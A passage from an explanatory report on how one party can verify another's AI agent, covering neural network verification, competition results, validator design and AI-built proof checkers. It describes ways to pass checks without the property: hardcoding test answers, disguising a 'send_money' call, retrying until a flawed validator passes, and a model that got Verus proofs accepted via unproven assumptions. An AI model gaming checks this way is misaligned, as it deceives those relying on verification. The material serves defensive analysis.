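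Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs. They still have trouble with the ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, an exact method may have to consider both cases, and *n* such ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case.

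Memory is also a limit. In one test, the weights of a single wide layer took up about 4 GB, but computing the bounds needed almost 27 GB. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory each one needed. For deeper networks, however, the two-GPU version had to use the simple range method in places, and the bounds became much looser.

An annual competition shows how far the field has come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. To solve a problem, a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. These are some of the results:

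| Network's task | Parameters | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying small images (CORA) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Generating a picture of a car at a given distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |

The aircraft problems originally took seconds to days to solve, and some runs didn't finish. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The picture generators are much larger, but each has only five inputs, which makes them easier to verify than their size suggests.

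Llama-3-8B, the language model in the earlier encryption tests, is about 58 times as large as the largest network in the competition, which had 138 million parameters. The gap is much wider among transformers, the type of network behind language models. The competition's image transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, because their designers made them small enough to verify. Llama-3-8B has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters.

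Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks then perform less well. One network in the competition, trained to withstand fairly large changes to an image, classified 57% of its unaltered test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay the same under every permitted change for only 35% of the images.

The properties are also modest. Most require only that small changes to an input don't change the answer. The networks in the competition that came closest to handling language had about 4,000 parameters each, and one of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier proves that the small network gives the same answer throughout a region around several rewordings of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model or a new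 rewording that falls outside the region. Proving that a model negotiates honestly would be a very different task, even if someone could state the property.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Their long-term goal is for tools to supply a proof whenever they report that no violation exists. A could check that proof in zero knowledge instead of proving every step of the verifier's search.

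Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is even possible to build some models with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

For now, B can get stronger guarantees about the wrapper around a language model than about the model itself. If the wrapper blocks every payment that isn't on an approved list, that limit holds whatever the model tries to do. B can rely only on tests and judgement to assess the model's choices within the limit.

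### Programs written to pass

If A knows the validator, A can write a program to satisfy it. Suppose the validator runs a program on 1,000 published test inputs. A can store the correct answers in a table and have the program do something else for every other input. If the validator searches the code for the command "send_money", A can have the program assemble that name from two halves while it runs. There is the same kind of gap between what a check covers and what its user wants to know in the case of Gong and colleagues' hollow language models, which match a declared architecture but do very little work.

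Programmers who use Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, can tell it to assume a statement without proof. If the statement is false, Verus can prove anything from it, including that a faulty program is correct. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that a model in an earlier project learned to get its programs accepted this way. The filters in another project rejected 12% of the candidate proofs as unsafe.

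A can also succeed by trying many versions, without understanding the validator at all. Suppose 1,000 agents apply to deal with B, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. The validator passes every good program and, by mistake, 1% of bad ones. If each new version of a bad program has the same 1% chance, the result depends heavily on how many versions an owner can try:

| Versions each owner can try | Bad agents that pass | Share of passing agents that are bad |
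|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95 | 9.5% |

If A makes 300 attempts, B learns almost nothing from a pass, and the chance that the agent is bad stays close to the initial 10%. When the validator is public, A can make these attempts on its own computer, and B sees only the version that passed.

A validator that requires a valid proof is much safer to publish. If the validator has no errors, it never passes a program that lacks the property, so A gains nothing from extra attempts. But A can still look for harmful behaviour that the property permits, such as the £10,000 contract.

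### Keeping the validator secret

With a secret validator, A has to submit each version to B, so B can limit the number of attempts. In the example, a limit of three would keep the share of bad agents among those that pass at 0.3%. The limit has to apply to A's owner under every name the owner uses. B should also replace the tests from time to time, since each verdict gives A some information about them.

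This secrecy has several disadvantages for A. B can use the verdict to learn something about A's code that has nothing to do with safety, as the earlier attacks on A's payment threshold showed. If A fails, it may not know what to fix, even if it would gladly have met B's requirement. A pass is also less useful to A's other trading partners, who don't know what B tested.

Secrecy has a drawback for B too. A can't prove a property without knowing what it is, so B can't require a proof from A if the validator is wholly secret. B then has to rely on its own analysis of the code or on tests, both of which can miss problems that a proof would rule out.

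A compromise is to publish the property and the way the tests are generated, but choose the test inputs only after A has committed to its code. A then knows what B is looking for but can't prepare answers to particular tests. Random tests still miss rare triggers, so B should ask for a proof wherever the property allows one.

### Checkers that AI agents build

Requiring proofs moves B's trust to the program that checks them. In work from November 2026, Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build such checkers and prove them correct. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust, and no human reviewed the code or the proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which the agents could not change afterwards.

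The checkers examine answers from solvers. When a solver finds an input that breaks a rule, anyone can check the answer by trying that input. An answer that no such input exists can't be checked this way, so Philipp's system accepts it only if the solver supplies a certificate and a verified checker approves the certificate. Most types of certificate have two separately written checkers, so an error in one is likely to show up as a disagreement.

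The system certified all 3,726 solver queries that arose in verifying 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves. Philipp designed the certificate format around these packages, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would do on other programs. The work also exposed errors in widely used tools. One checker, drat-trim, accepted a "proof" that variable 8 being true contradicted variable 10 being false. The 10 was written as 010, which drat-trim read as an octal number equal to 8.

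Philipp then tested the system with attacks. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, but the ordinary software that policed the agents had six gaps. For example, it accepted all seven meaningless tests, including an empty one and one that compared a file with itself. After repairs, the system stopped every attack on the list, but Philipp notes that this doesn't show it would stop new variants.

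The specifications remain the weaker part. One requires only that if the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. A checker could meet this specification and still reject valid certificates whenever its input contained a secret trigger, or send everything it read to an outsider. Philipp didn't build either of these, but argues that only someone reviewing the specification could prevent them. Both would matter to A, because B could use the first to turn away a competitor's good code, and the second would leak A's program.

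Reviewing a specification is difficult. Another part of the system checks that the solver receives the right question, and four of the six independent reviews of that part's specification found faults, although the software had reported complete success every time. The agents also write the specifications, and nearly all of them use the same model, so a reviewing agent may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the specification.

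### Training a verifier to ask questions

When nobody can write an exact specification, B might use a model that has learned from examples to judge programs. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) train a weaker model, the verifier, to question a stronger one, the prover, before accepting or rejecting its claim. The prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts, even if the right answer is to reject, so the verifier has to learn questions that expose false claims.

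The method borrows from complexity theory, where a verifier with limited computing power can solve much harder problems by questioning a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that their models form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier fixes its strategy first and the prover then chooses its best response. Both are scored on the worst case, not the average.

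In their first experiment, the task was to decide whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) had the same structure. The data were 10,000 graphs with about ten points each, and the verifier was too limited to solve the task reliably by itself. When it could question the prover, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly. A simple strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the corresponding point in the other. When the prover sent one message and the verifier could not ask anything, performance did not improve.

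The second experiment is closer to what B needs. The models had to decide whether a Python program did what a plain-English description required. For each programming problem, the researchers took two correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini add a subtle bug to one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both trained for eight rounds.

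Verifiers that could question one or two provers improved most, and their accuracy was around 11% higher than a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each case ten times and counted those the verifier got wrong every time. Most forms of questioning reduced this number, and questioning two provers reduced it most.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the training method. The models learned only from conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. The verifier trained alone rejected too many programs at first, and this selection strengthened that tendency. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the right answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably. The same change reduced the number of cases that the questioning verifiers always got wrong.

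B would face two obstacles in using this method on A's agent. First, the verifier in the experiment could read the program, so A would have to run the verifier under encryption or in trusted hardware to keep the agent's code secret. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a zero-knowledge version, but it limits what the verifier learns from the prover's messages and doesn't hide the program. Second, the verifier needs examples with known answers. The programming problems came with test cases that provided these answers, but no comparable collection of programs correctly labelled "trustworthy" exists.

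Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method in its current form does not guarantee safety. In theory, a valid verifier withstands every possible prover, but in the experiments the verifier was trained against only one or two. The training also teaches the prover to mislead, and A could use such a prover against a verifier that was never trained against it.
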